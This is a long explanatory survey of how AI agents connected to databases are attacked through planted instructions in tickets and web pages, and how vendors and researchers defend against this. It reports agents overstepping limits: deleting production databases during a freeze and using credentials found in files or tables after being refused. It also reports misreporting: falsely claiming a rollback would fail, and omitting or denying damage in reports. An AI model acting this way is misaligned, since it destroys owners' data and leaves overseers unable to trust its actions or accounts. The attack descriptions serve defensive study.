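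The test covers data theft but not data destruction. A planted request to delete tickets needs only untrusted text and a role that can delete, not access to private data or a way to send it out. The nightly clean-up agent could erase a customer's complaint even if it had no way to send anything to a customer.

### Supabase's changes and its reply

Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which disputes the claim that the connector bypasses row-level security. The company says the rules remain fully enforced, although the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This is compatible with Willison's account, because PostgreSQL applies the rules to each role and `service_role` is exempt from them. An app owner who relied on the rules for protection would still lose the tokens.

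Supabase had also added warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested these warnings on weaker models, which it expected to be easier to fool, and experimented with a second model that looked for dangerous content. The company concedes that both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

The post's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data that customers depend on, and to use a test database or anonymized records instead. Its author at first wanted to criticize the demonstration's set-up, but then accepted that many people who build apps with AI work alone, have no security team and develop directly on the live database. Advice that requires a separate test database may therefore not reach the people who need it most.

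Supabase also recommends that users approve each tool call manually, but warns that they will tire of doing so. Its settings can limit the connector to one project or to selected groups of tools. According to the connector's documentation, read-only mode in the current version runs SQL as a PostgreSQL user with read-only access and disables the other tools that make changes. This is more reliable than the text checks that auditors found in other connectors, because the database itself rejects writes. Supabase recommends turning on read-only mode by default. The mode does not stop planted text from making the model include personal data in an answer, which Supabase names as its main remaining concern.

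In the same reply, Supabase said that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through the connector. The company is well placed to receive such reports, but it also has an interest in the answer. This kind of theft is also easy to miss, because the database log would show valid queries from an authorized connection. To detect it, somebody would have to notice an odd message in a ticket and realize where it came from.

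The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* recounts a comparable case from early 2026. Researchers at PromptArmor showed that text in an untrusted code repository could make Snowflake's Cortex Code agent use the user's stored credentials to copy out and drop tables. Snowflake fixed the flaw in February. The official vulnerability record, republished by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE as *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), rates the severity at 8.3 and notes that success depends on the model and can vary between attempts.

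### Database servers without a login

Unlike a demonstration on invented data, a scan can find weaknesses in systems that companies are running. In July 2026 the security company UpGuard (2026) searched the public internet for DBHub, a connector for PostgreSQL, MySQL and three other databases. It found 31 exposed servers. The tool for running SQL was active on 25 of them, and UpGuard sampled data from 22. Several held personal information or medical records, and two contained passwords for other services in plain text.

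DBHub's network interface has no login, a gap someone had pointed out on GitHub a year earlier. It also offers a web page where anyone who finds the server can type and run a SELECT query, without prompt injection or even a model. By default, the page lists the last 100 queries, which helps visitors identify interesting tables.

A database behind a firewall can still be exposed, because a stranger who reaches the connector can use its connection to the database. DBHub has a read-only mode, a row limit and a query time limit, but an attacker can still read records within all three. The remedy is to require a login or keep the connector off the public internet. StarTree's connector for Apache Pinot had the same weakness.

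The count of 31 exposed servers is a minimum, since a scan can miss some. The exposure rate among all DBHub users is unknown, because nobody knows how many servers are on private networks. UpGuard's 81% is the share of *exposed* servers on which SQL could run. The scan also does not show whether criminals had already found these servers.

### Deletions without an attacker

The best-known cases of agents destroying company databases involved no attacker, but an agent that can delete a database by mistake could also delete one after reading a planted instruction.

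#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It did so during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

The freeze was an instruction to the model. The agent still had access to the production database, so it could run the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. After that change, an agent working on a new feature should not be able to reach the live data.

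The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. It did work, and Lemkin got back data he might have lost permanently if he had believed the agent. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its case is the best documented of 2026 because both the company and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane reports that Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is a separate area for testing. It found mismatched credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps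 its files.

To do this, the agent looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent called Railway's API, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

The volume also held its own backups. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving at rental desks to collect their cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

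Railway restored all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the company's side. The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failure. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

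Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but admits that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a token can reach, whereas Crane wanted limits on what it could do there. A token restricted to the production project might still have allowed the deletion.

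Crane also published the agent's "confession", which lists the safety rules it had broken. Replit's agent similarly said that it had panicked. Such statements are weak evidence of what caused a deletion, because models write them when asked for an explanation. They do suggest that the rules were in the model's instructions and did not stop it. Crane drew much the same conclusion and, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

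#### What permissions and backups decided

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares these two cases with a third. In February 2026 an agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran a command that removes cloud resources, using an outdated record of those resources. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots.

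| Case | What made the deletion possible | Backups lost with the data | What restored the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access to production during development work | None reported | The platform's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Permission to remove cloud infrastructure | Automated snapshots | A snapshot that AWS support held internally |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole account in a readable file | Backups on the same volume | Off-site backups that Railway held |

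Kaya and colleagues observe that in each case, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were also lucky, since both depended on copies their providers had kept for other reasons.

Unlike in the ticket route, the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club removed the disk or server underneath the database without sending the database a query, so a restricted database role would not have helped. A provider's protection against the loss of a disk, in turn, may not help after a DROP is sent through a query tool.

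A Railway customer ran into this second problem when an accidental command dropped a schema, which in PostgreSQL is a named group of tables. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for the kind of recovery that PocketOS received. According to the reply, the two situations are very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event. A DROP leaves the volume in place, so Railway has no deleted volume to restore.

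Kaya and colleagues also tested whether other agents use credentials they come across, as the agent at PocketOS did. They gave small models restricted database roles and left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. The agents had usually just been refused permission for something, and most were trying to change a table's structure. The researchers counted these cases after seeing their results. In the one task they had designed in advance to test this behaviour, no agent found the credential. The rates therefore need confirmation, and they are weak evidence of how a model as large as Claude Opus 4.6 would behave.

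The same experiment suggests that a company can't always rely on an agent to report its own damage. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused damage, it left no usable account, mostly because it reached its 15-turn limit before writing a report. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the damaging change.

### Planted instructions on live web pages

Outsiders plant instructions for AI systems on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. It confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million searched. Searches through two other services brought the total to about 15,400.

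Most of these instructions had little to do with theft or deletion. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the archive, often to interfere with programs that copy their content. Outsiders put the other 19% on other people's sites, for example in job advertisements or comments, so these are more like a planted support ticket.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether such instructions worked by having 13 models summarize affected pages in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Support tickets are usually plain text, so the higher figure may be more relevant to a support desk. However, the trials measured only whether a model followed an instruction while summarizing, and none of the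 models had access to a database.

Some planted instructions do call for destruction. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a live page with a hidden comment telling any AI system that read it to delete its database. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the attackers' aims that the team identified, second only to making a model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. These are shares of the planted instructions that Unit 42 detected, not of all web pages, and they do not measure how often the attempts worked. At least one destructive instruction was aimed at programs that copy websites, so its author may have wanted to deter copying more than to attack a particular company.

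Google and the security company Forcepoint published results from further searches of live pages in April, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Such searches cannot reach a company's private ticket queue, where a stored injection against a data agent would probably sit. Searches for known phrases also miss attacks with unusual wording, such as the job advertisement that imitated an agent's working notes.

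### Why confirmed attacks on databases remain rare in public

Early in 2026, Pedro and colleagues wrote that fully public reports of customer databases dropped through prompt-to-SQL injection were still rare. They suggested this was because companies disclose little and systems that connect models to databases are fairly new. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case appears to have become public since.

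Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* republishes a security vendor's own demonstration, though its title reads like an incident report. Replit and PocketOS lost real data, but nobody had injected anything. Someone counting news stories about agents and deleted databases could easily include all three as attacks.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) keeps such cases apart. It contains 487 records of agent-related events, involving systems from databases to physical robots, that became public between 2022 and September 2026. It counts a record as real harm only if a real party suffered a consequence.

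| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the registry's records, 285 in all, are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. The 92 harmful attacks show that criminals target AI agents and the systems around them, but not all 92 were attacks on databases, which the registry does not count separately.

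The share of records that involve harm does not measure the risk of running an agent either. Of the 336 cases in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the most prolific source, a single independent researcher's website, raises the share to 31%, because none of its 75 records in this group involved harm. The figure depends heavily on who publishes what. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn readers not to use the counts to estimate how often agents fail. Such an estimate would also require the number of agents that ran without trouble, which nobody records.

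Incident reports can also leave out near misses. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off per-command approval because it slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents sent DROP TABLE commands to production. Both commands removed temporary tables that the developer had just created and planned to rebuild. The company's review found the commands authorized and harmless, so it did not treat them as security incidents, although no safeguard independent of the agents protected the company's other tables.

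## Tests of query checks, filters and guard models

A company can use software to inspect the prompt sent to the model, the query sent to the database, or the rows the database returns. Pedro and colleagues tested all three approaches against the attacks from their job-board experiments. They built LangShield, a set of extensions that adds three hooks to LangChain. At each hook, LangChain passes text to a defence, which can return it unchanged, alter it, or stop the run with an error.

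| LangShield defence | Where it acts | Attacks it stops | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloading | The prompt | Listing all users' details; reading another user's email address | Not reported |
| Query checking | The generated query | Deleting a table, with or without a rule in the prompt; changing a record; changing an email address through a planted advertisement | 0.7 ms |
| Query rewriting | The generated query | Listing all users' details; reading another user's email address | 1.87 ms |
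| Guard model | The rows from the database | Both attacks through a planted advertisement | About a second |

Using fixed rules to both check and rewrite queries stops six of the seven attacks in under three milliseconds. It doesn't stop the planted advertisement that makes the chatbot say there are no jobs. The query in that attack is exactly what the visitor asked for, so only a defence that inspects the rows can detect the attack.

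### Putting the user's data in the prompt

With preloading, the program fetches the logged-in user's record before the first question and adds it to the prompt. If the user asks for their email address, the model can answer without a query. Preloading suits a short record better than a table of tickets because the model must process the added text with each request and its input length is limited.

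Preloading removes the need for a query, but a model that can still reach the users table may query it when an attacker asks. Preloading therefore protects data reliably only if the developer also cuts off that access. Pedro and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive data in tables that the model cannot reach.

### Checking and rewriting the query

LangShield's query check parses the SQL and allows only SELECT statements, regardless of which model wrote the query or how the attacker worded the request. However, the connector audits found that a SELECT can also do harm, and the check would block an agent whose job is to delete duplicate tickets.

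Rewriting protects data that a SELECT could disclose. Suppose user 5 asks for everyone's email address and the model writes:

`SELECT email FROM users`

LangShield changes this to:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The inner query selects only user 5's row, so the outer query can return only that user's address. If user 5 claims to be user 2, the model might add `WHERE user_id = 2` to its query. The rewritten query would then search for user 2 in a result that contains only user 5's row, and return nothing. The program takes the number 5 from the login, so nothing the user types can change it.

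Rewriting protects only the sensitive tables that the developer lists, each with its condition, in a configuration file. Rewriting also does little against a stored injection when the person asking has wide access, such as a support manager who may read every ticket.

### A second model that reads the results

LangShield's guard model reads the query results and outputs True if they appear to contain an injection. If it does, the program stops before the main model sees the rows. The guard has no access to the database, so planted text can get past the guard but cannot make it run a query.

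Pedro and colleagues tested three versions of the guard on 60 planted texts written by the two security analysts they had hired. They compared the guard with Rebuff, an open-source detector for prompt injection in general.

| What the guard received or did | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query results only | 55% | 98% |
| Results and the user's question | 88% | 95% |
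| Results and question, with written reasoning before the verdict | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff, for comparison | 78% | 80% |

Including the user's question helped GPT-3.5 a great deal, perhaps because it shows which parts of the results are out of place. GPT-4's three scores differ by only about three texts out of 60, too few to show which version works best with it. The researchers chose the third version, running on GPT-3.5.

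To save time, they put a small classifier in front of the large model, using a version of the language model DeBERTa already trained to detect injections. The large model reads the results only if the classifier doesn't flag them. This cut the total time for the 60 texts from 147 seconds to 64. The paper gives an average of 0.43 seconds per sample, but 64 seconds for 60 texts is just over one second each.

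The saving would be smaller in normal use, because it comes from skipping the large model when the classifier detects an attack. Most query results are harmless, and those have to go through both models.

### Why a detection rate of 99.55% overstates the protection

In the final test, the guard flagged all but five of 1,120 malicious texts (99.55%). In a separate test, it flagged none of 150 harmless query results. Both results are good, but neither reliably predicts how the guard would perform at a company today.

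The 1,120 texts came from far fewer original ideas, because Pedro and colleagues started with the analysts' planted texts and had a model produce more from them. They had also chosen the guard's design because it did best on 60 texts from the same analysts. A high score on variations of familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that the guard would detect an attack that somebody else invents.

The test is also old. The analysts wrote their texts to manipulate chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the guard ran on GPT-3.5. A newer model might make a better guard, but attackers have had more than two years to improve.

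Most importantly, the analysts attacked applications that had no guard. An adaptive attacker who knows or suspects there is a defence keeps changing the attack until it gets through, and can then reuse the text that worked. A guard that misses five texts in 1,120 could therefore let such an attacker succeed more often than once in 224 attempts. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks might get past the guard.

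Later research suggests that testing against adaptive attacks matters a great deal. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan et al., 2025) tested eight defences and got past all of them, with attack success rates above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original reports for most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rates above 90% for most of them, including filters built from small classifiers like the one in LangShield. Neither study tested LangShield, but its guard has had no comparable test that would justify more confidence in it.

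The result for harmless text may not hold for real tickets, because GPT-4 generated the 150 samples. Real tickets are messier, and some contain legitimate requests that a guard may mistake for attacks. Even if the samples were realistic, zero false alarms in 150 tests would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

A rate in that range could make the guard impractical. Suppose a company checks 10,000 query results a day, one of them contains a real attack, and the guard wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would face about 100 false alarms for each real one. If they ignored the alarms or switched the guard off as a result, its detection rate would no longer matter.

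### Training a model to keep instructions apart from data

A guard model does not change the main model. Developers can instead train the main model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, which protects it even when filters fail to detect an attack.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method in *StruQ*. The name stands for "structured queries", but these are structured prompts and have nothing to do with SQL. The method has two parts:

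1. **Separate fields.** Reserved markers divide the prompt into an instruction from the company and data from elsewhere. A program deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an outsider cannot imitate the boundary.
2. **Training on planted instructions.** The developers add unrelated instructions to the data field of some training examples. The correct answer in each case follows only the company's instruction.

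A training example might ask for a summary of a ticket that contains a request to list every customer, and the correct answer is just the summary. The markers work somewhat like quotation marks in SQL, except that the model is only trained to follow them.

*SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), keeps the separate fields but also shows the model a bad answer for each example, one that follows the planted instruction. It then uses direct preference optimisation, a common training method that makes good answers more likely relative to bad ones. Liu and colleagues, who build on the same method for databases, give the formula. For a good answer *g* and a bad answer *b*, training reduces this quantity:

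`−log σ(β × R(g) − β × R(b))`

R is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight the comparison gets. The quantity shrinks as R(g) rises above R(b), so the model learns both to write the summary and to avoid obeying the ticket.

In their developers' tests, StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to below 2%, and SecAlign kept the rate below 10% for various attacks, including some more sophisticated than those in its training. These tests used small open models and ordinary text tasks, not SQL. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, and defeated both of these with adaptive attacks. Such training can still stop many attacks by people who make only a few attempts.

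### Training a model to refuse what a user may not see

Other researchers have trained models to recognise when a question asks for protected data. This covers questions an employee types to the model, but not text planted in a ticket.

Liu and colleagues' SAFENLIDB aims to protect secrets that a user could infer by combining several answers. A model first writes privacy rules for sample databases, such as a ban on linking students' names to their learning disabilities. It then writes sequences of questions that would break a rule, and harmless sequences that look similar. For each sequence, another model writes reasoning about privacy and the SQL. Liu and colleagues train a small model on these examples and then apply preference optimisation. In each preference pair, the bad answer is wrong about privacy, the SQL or both, and any part it gets right is the same in both answers.

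They measured how often models correctly classified a question as safe or unsafe, on two sets of test questions:

| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 52.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 63.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 60.2% | 79.1% |

Small models that a company can run on its own computers did better than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. But Llama improved about three times as much on ShieldSQL, which Liu and colleagues created with the same process as their training data, as it did on SecureSQL. SecureSQL came from other researchers, so it is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar questions.

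On SecureSQL, the trained Llama model had higher overall accuracy and wrongly refused far fewer harmless questions, but it caught only 45.0% of direct requests for protected data, the simplest case, down from 74.1%. On ShieldSQL, it still misjudged about 16% of the harmless conversations.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of rule, based on which tables and columns each user may read. The researchers used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions with matching SQL, and gave each database four roles. One role could read everything, while the others could read only some of the tables, only some of the columns, or very little. The model had to write a query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

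The researchers compared a single prompt, a second model that checked the finished query against the rules, and extra training on Spider. These are the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Design | Spider: forbidden requests refused | Spider: refusals that were correct | BIRD: forbidden requests refused | BIRD: refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
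| One prompt | 56% | 64% | 61% | 50% |
| Second model checks the query | 84% | 91% | 87% | 77% |
| Extra training on Spider | 93% | 94% | 81% | 56% |

Training worked best on Spider but carried over poorly to BIRD, whose databases are larger and have longer lists of rules. On BIRD, the trained model let through about one forbidden request in five, and almost half of its refusals were wrong. The separate check held up better, but longer rules made all three designs less reliable. For the check using GPT-4o mini, the F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, fell from 0.90 with short rules to 0.69 with long ones.

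The users asked honest questions and the prompt stated their roles correctly, so the errors show how unreliable the models were without an attacker trying to mislead them.

Klisura and colleagues judged which answers were correct using a program that compares the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. This check is easy for ordinary software, which can apply the rule exactly every time once the SQL exists. Training a model to refuse may spare an employee a pointless query, but it is a poor substitute for this check.

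### How well the 2026 models resist injections

Developers of large commercial models now train them to resist prompt injection and publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Recent models score much better than the older ones used in the database experiments, but their scores depend heavily on the test.

One influential test comes from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far. Opus 5 did slightly better in July. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent, which reads and operates web pages, failed in all 129 test scenarios.

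Part of the protection for browser agents comes from safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports that without them, 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in Anthropic's browser test when the model reasoned before acting. With the safeguards on, 0.5% succeeded. The lower figure may not apply to a company that connects the same model to its database through other software, because that setup may not have the safeguards.

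OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors. OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 come from a harder test, in which another model, GPT-Red, generated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on Sol, one of the three versions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in emails, files, web pages or tool responses succeeded 3.77% of the time. A data agent receives query results as tool responses, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

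Repeated attempts can greatly raise these rates. For an agent that controls a computer screen using Opus 4.6, an earlier 2026 model, VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain after 25. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some test cases and almost never in others, so an average can be a poor guide to any one company's agent.

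None of these figures measures how often a planted ticket makes a model run an unwanted SQL query. A demonstration by the security company Reco is closer to that case. A user asked a sales agent running Fable 5 to draft a follow-up message, and a note in a customer record contained an instruction to look up a different company's deals. The agent's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, said to treat such notes as data and never follow them. The agent ran the unrelated query anyway and presented this to the user as a helpful check for an existing deal.

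Reco sells security products and chose which case to show, so this single success cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks work. It shows that even a model with a low attack success rate on Gray Swan's test can follow planted text when the requested action looks like part of its normal work. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with planted SQL on their data agents.

### What vendors have deployed

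Database companies have added similar defences to their products. Supabase wraps query results in warnings, which rely on the main model's judgement, and has also tried classifiers that add a separate check. It did not publish success rates from before and after introducing these measures, so outsiders cannot tell how much either one reduced the risk.

Starburst, another data platform, by default instructs its assistant to treat instructions in query results as data. It can also restrict the assistant's SQL tool to the data that a session concerns, which would limit the damage if the model broke this rule. In the documentation for its Galaxy service, Starburst warns that it does not actively scan external MCP tools. A company that adds its own ticket connector should therefore not assume that Starburst checks the tickets.

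Snowflake trained a language model on injection attacks to serve as a dedicated guard. The guard reads what each tool returns, including rows from a query. It adds to a basic protection that is always on and compares text with known injection techniques. Snowflake made the guard generally available for its coding agent in April 2026, as announced in *Cortex AI Guardrails (General availability)* (2026), and extended it to Cortex Agents on May 14.

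Snowflake (2026) says that the guard intercepts this output before it reaches the agent's model, but also that it runs in parallel with the agent and adds no delay. These claims are hard to reconcile, because holding back rows until the guard has read them must take some time, while a guard that runs alongside the agent might give its warning only after the agent has sent another query. Snowflake also says that the guard notifies the agent's model of an attack, so the protection may depend partly on how that model responds.

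The guard is off until an administrator enables it, according to Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails*. Government accounts cannot use it, and all others must first allow Snowflake to process model requests in other regions. Customers pay by the amount of text the guard scans, which could become expensive for an agent that reads every incoming ticket.

Snowflake describes the guard as highly accurate and warns that it may occasionally flag legitimate prompts, but neither its announcement nor its documentation gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Every scan is logged, so customers can find false alarms by reviewing the flagged ones. Missed attacks are harder to find because the log records them as ordinary scans. To measure its own detection rate, a company would have to plant harmless instructions, such as a request to count refunds, in test tickets and see how many the guard flags.

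## Limits enforced by the database: permissions, fixed queries and recovery

A database enforces permissions without interpreting what any text means. If a role has no right to delete tickets, the database rejects every DELETE from that role on the tickets table, whichever model generated it and whatever was in the model's input. A guard model has a detection rate because it classifies text and can misclassify it. The evidence for permissions is the database's documented behaviour, so there is no attack success rate to report. The main uncertainty is whether a company has set the permissions correctly.

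Some connector makers rank the two kinds of protection in the same order. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode*, which documents a connector for another database, describes read-only mode as an extra layer and calls database permissions the "authoritative boundary".

### Roles and least privilege

In Snowflake, an administrator grants a role privileges, such as SELECT or DELETE on a particular table, and then grants the role to users. Under the principle of least privilege, a role gets only the privileges its task requires. For PostgreSQL, AWS advises giving a read-only connector only the rights to connect, use the relevant schemas and run SELECT. A connector that writes should get INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE only on the tables it has to change.

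A role's own list of grants may not show everything an agent can access, because the role can inherit privileges from other roles and automatically receive privileges on tables created later. *Securing Snowflake Cortex* (2026), from the security vendor Obsidian Security, argues that an agent's actual access is the sum of all these privileges. Snowflake advises against granting access to all current and future tables just to make an MCP client work.

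### Whose role the agent uses

According to Snowflake's *Access control and authentication*, Cortex Agents work with the roles of the person who calls them. The company's other query services follow the same rule:

| Service | Role that counts | What the role needs | Can it change data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex Agents | The caller's | USAGE on the agent, and privileges on whatever its tools use | Yes, for example through a stored procedure |
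| Cortex Analyst, offered through the MCP server | The caller's | SELECT on the semantic view | No, it returns the SQL without running it |
| SQL execution tool of the MCP server | The caller's | Privileges on every table in the query | Yes, unless read-only mode is on |

If the caller cannot use one of an agent's tools, the agent by default continues with the rest. Snowflake introduced this behaviour so that a single agent could serve people with different privileges.

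Many people hold several roles, and a request that names no role runs under the user's default role. Claude cannot ask the MCP server for a particular role, so its requests use the default. If an administrator's default role controls the whole account, the agent gets that control too. Snowflake recommends giving users of the MCP server a limited default role and leaving secondary roles off, since these add their privileges to those of the main role.

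Developers who build their own agents often skip all this and connect through one shared service account. Every user then gets the same view of the data, as the access-control vendor Immuta points out in Immuta's *How to Build a Governed RAG Agent in Snowflake*. The choice of role decides what happens in cases like these:

| What happens | Asking user's role | Restricted, read-only role | Shared account with broad rights |
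|---|---|---|---|
| A trainee who may only read tickets asks for a deletion | Rejected | Rejected | Runs |
| A trainee asks for records that only managers may see | Rejected | Rejected, if the role excludes those records | Returned |
| A manager asks for a summary, and a planted ticket makes the model write a DELETE | Runs | Rejected | Runs |
| A manager asks for a deletion | Runs | Rejected | Runs |

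Only the read-only role stops both the trainee's deletion and the planted one, at the price of sending the manager elsewhere for legitimate deletions.

A service account is still the right choice for the nightly clean-up, because that job takes no requests from users. Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes a special type of user for agents that act on their own authority. Giving such an account broad rights is dangerous when people with narrower rights can use it.

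### A ceiling on the agent's privileges

A company can get the effect of the read-only role without creating a second role for every employee. With the feature that Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* documents, an administrator sets a ceiling that applies whenever an agent is active. The session then has only the privileges that appear in both sets:

`session's privileges = user's privileges ∩ ceiling`

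Typical permission limits let agents read production data but write only in a test database. No query run in the session can raise these limits, though an administrator can change them from outside it.

David C wanted an agent's privileges to drop when it reads a customer's text. The ceiling is a cruder version of that rule because it applies from the agent's first query. Nobody has to track what the agent has read, but the agent is restricted even when it has read nothing suspicious.

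The ceiling has gaps. Some stored procedures run with their owner's privileges, so they can still change tables under a ceiling that allows only reading and running programs. Snowflake therefore offers a ready-made read-only ceiling that excludes all stored procedures. Blocking a powerful role does not help if the user's main role has inherited that role's privileges, because the main role keeps them.

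The ceiling also depends on Snowflake recognizing that an agent is active. Snowflake recognizes its own agents and anything that connects through its MCP server. According to Snowflake, an outside program that acts for a user with only an access token looks like the user, so the ceiling does not apply to it.

### Hiding rows and columns

A role that can read the tickets table can read every row, which is too much for a chat that is open to customers. Row-level security narrows this down. Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* gives an example that filters sales by region, and the same method works for customers:

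```sql
CREATE ROW ACCESS POLICY own_tickets
  AS (customer STRING) RETURNS BOOLEAN ->
    customer = SYS_CONTEXT('SNOWFLAKE$SESSION_ATTRIBUTES', 'customer_id');
```

The application takes the customer's number from the login and attaches it to the session before any of the model's SQL runs. It makes the number read-only, so no query can change it. Once the administrator applies the policy to the table, the database returns only that customer's tickets, even if the model's query omits the condition by mistake or because of an attacker's instructions.

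LangShield's query rewriting has a similar effect but protects only queries that pass through LangShield, whereas a policy on the table covers every program that reads the table. However, the application has to call Snowflake's agent interface directly, because agent tools on the MCP server do not accept such attributes. Snowflake makes customers responsible for writing the policy correctly and suggests testing it without the agent first.

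Some roles bypass row-level security, including PostgreSQL superusers and Supabase's `service_role`, which exposed the private tokens in the support-ticket demonstration. AWS warns that the main administrator accounts of its managed databases also bypass it.

Column masking replaces a value in the query's result. Classmethod's *I tried masking PII only when using Snowflake CoCo with Snowflake's IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED* demonstrates a policy that hides a column from agents but not from people. This one-line version, in which `val` is the real value, does the same:

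```sql
IFF(SYS_CONTEXT('SNOWFLAKE$CURRENT', 'IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED')::BOOLEAN, 'hidden', val)
```

If this policy covers the email column, the model never receives the addresses from that column, so planted text cannot make it disclose them. Snowflake's *Attribute-based access control (ABAC) using tag-based policies* shows how an administrator can apply such a policy to a whole schema at once by attaching a tag. Masking does not remove an address that a customer has typed into the body of a ticket. Like the ceiling, it also fails when Snowflake doesn't recognize the agent, which then gets the real values.

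### Fixed queries

A company can also stop the model from writing SQL. A programmer prepares a set of queries, and the model chooses one and fills in the values. One such query might list recent tickets with a given label:

`SELECT id, created_at FROM tickets WHERE label = :label AND created_at >= :since`

On Snowflake's MCP server, the programmer writes the query in a function or stored procedure and offers that as a tool. In Snowflake's examples, the tool's description gives each input a type, such as number or text. The model can supply an unexpected value, but it cannot add a table, remove a condition or append a second statement. Fixing the query in advance restores the protection of a parameterised query, which is lost when an agent writes the whole query.

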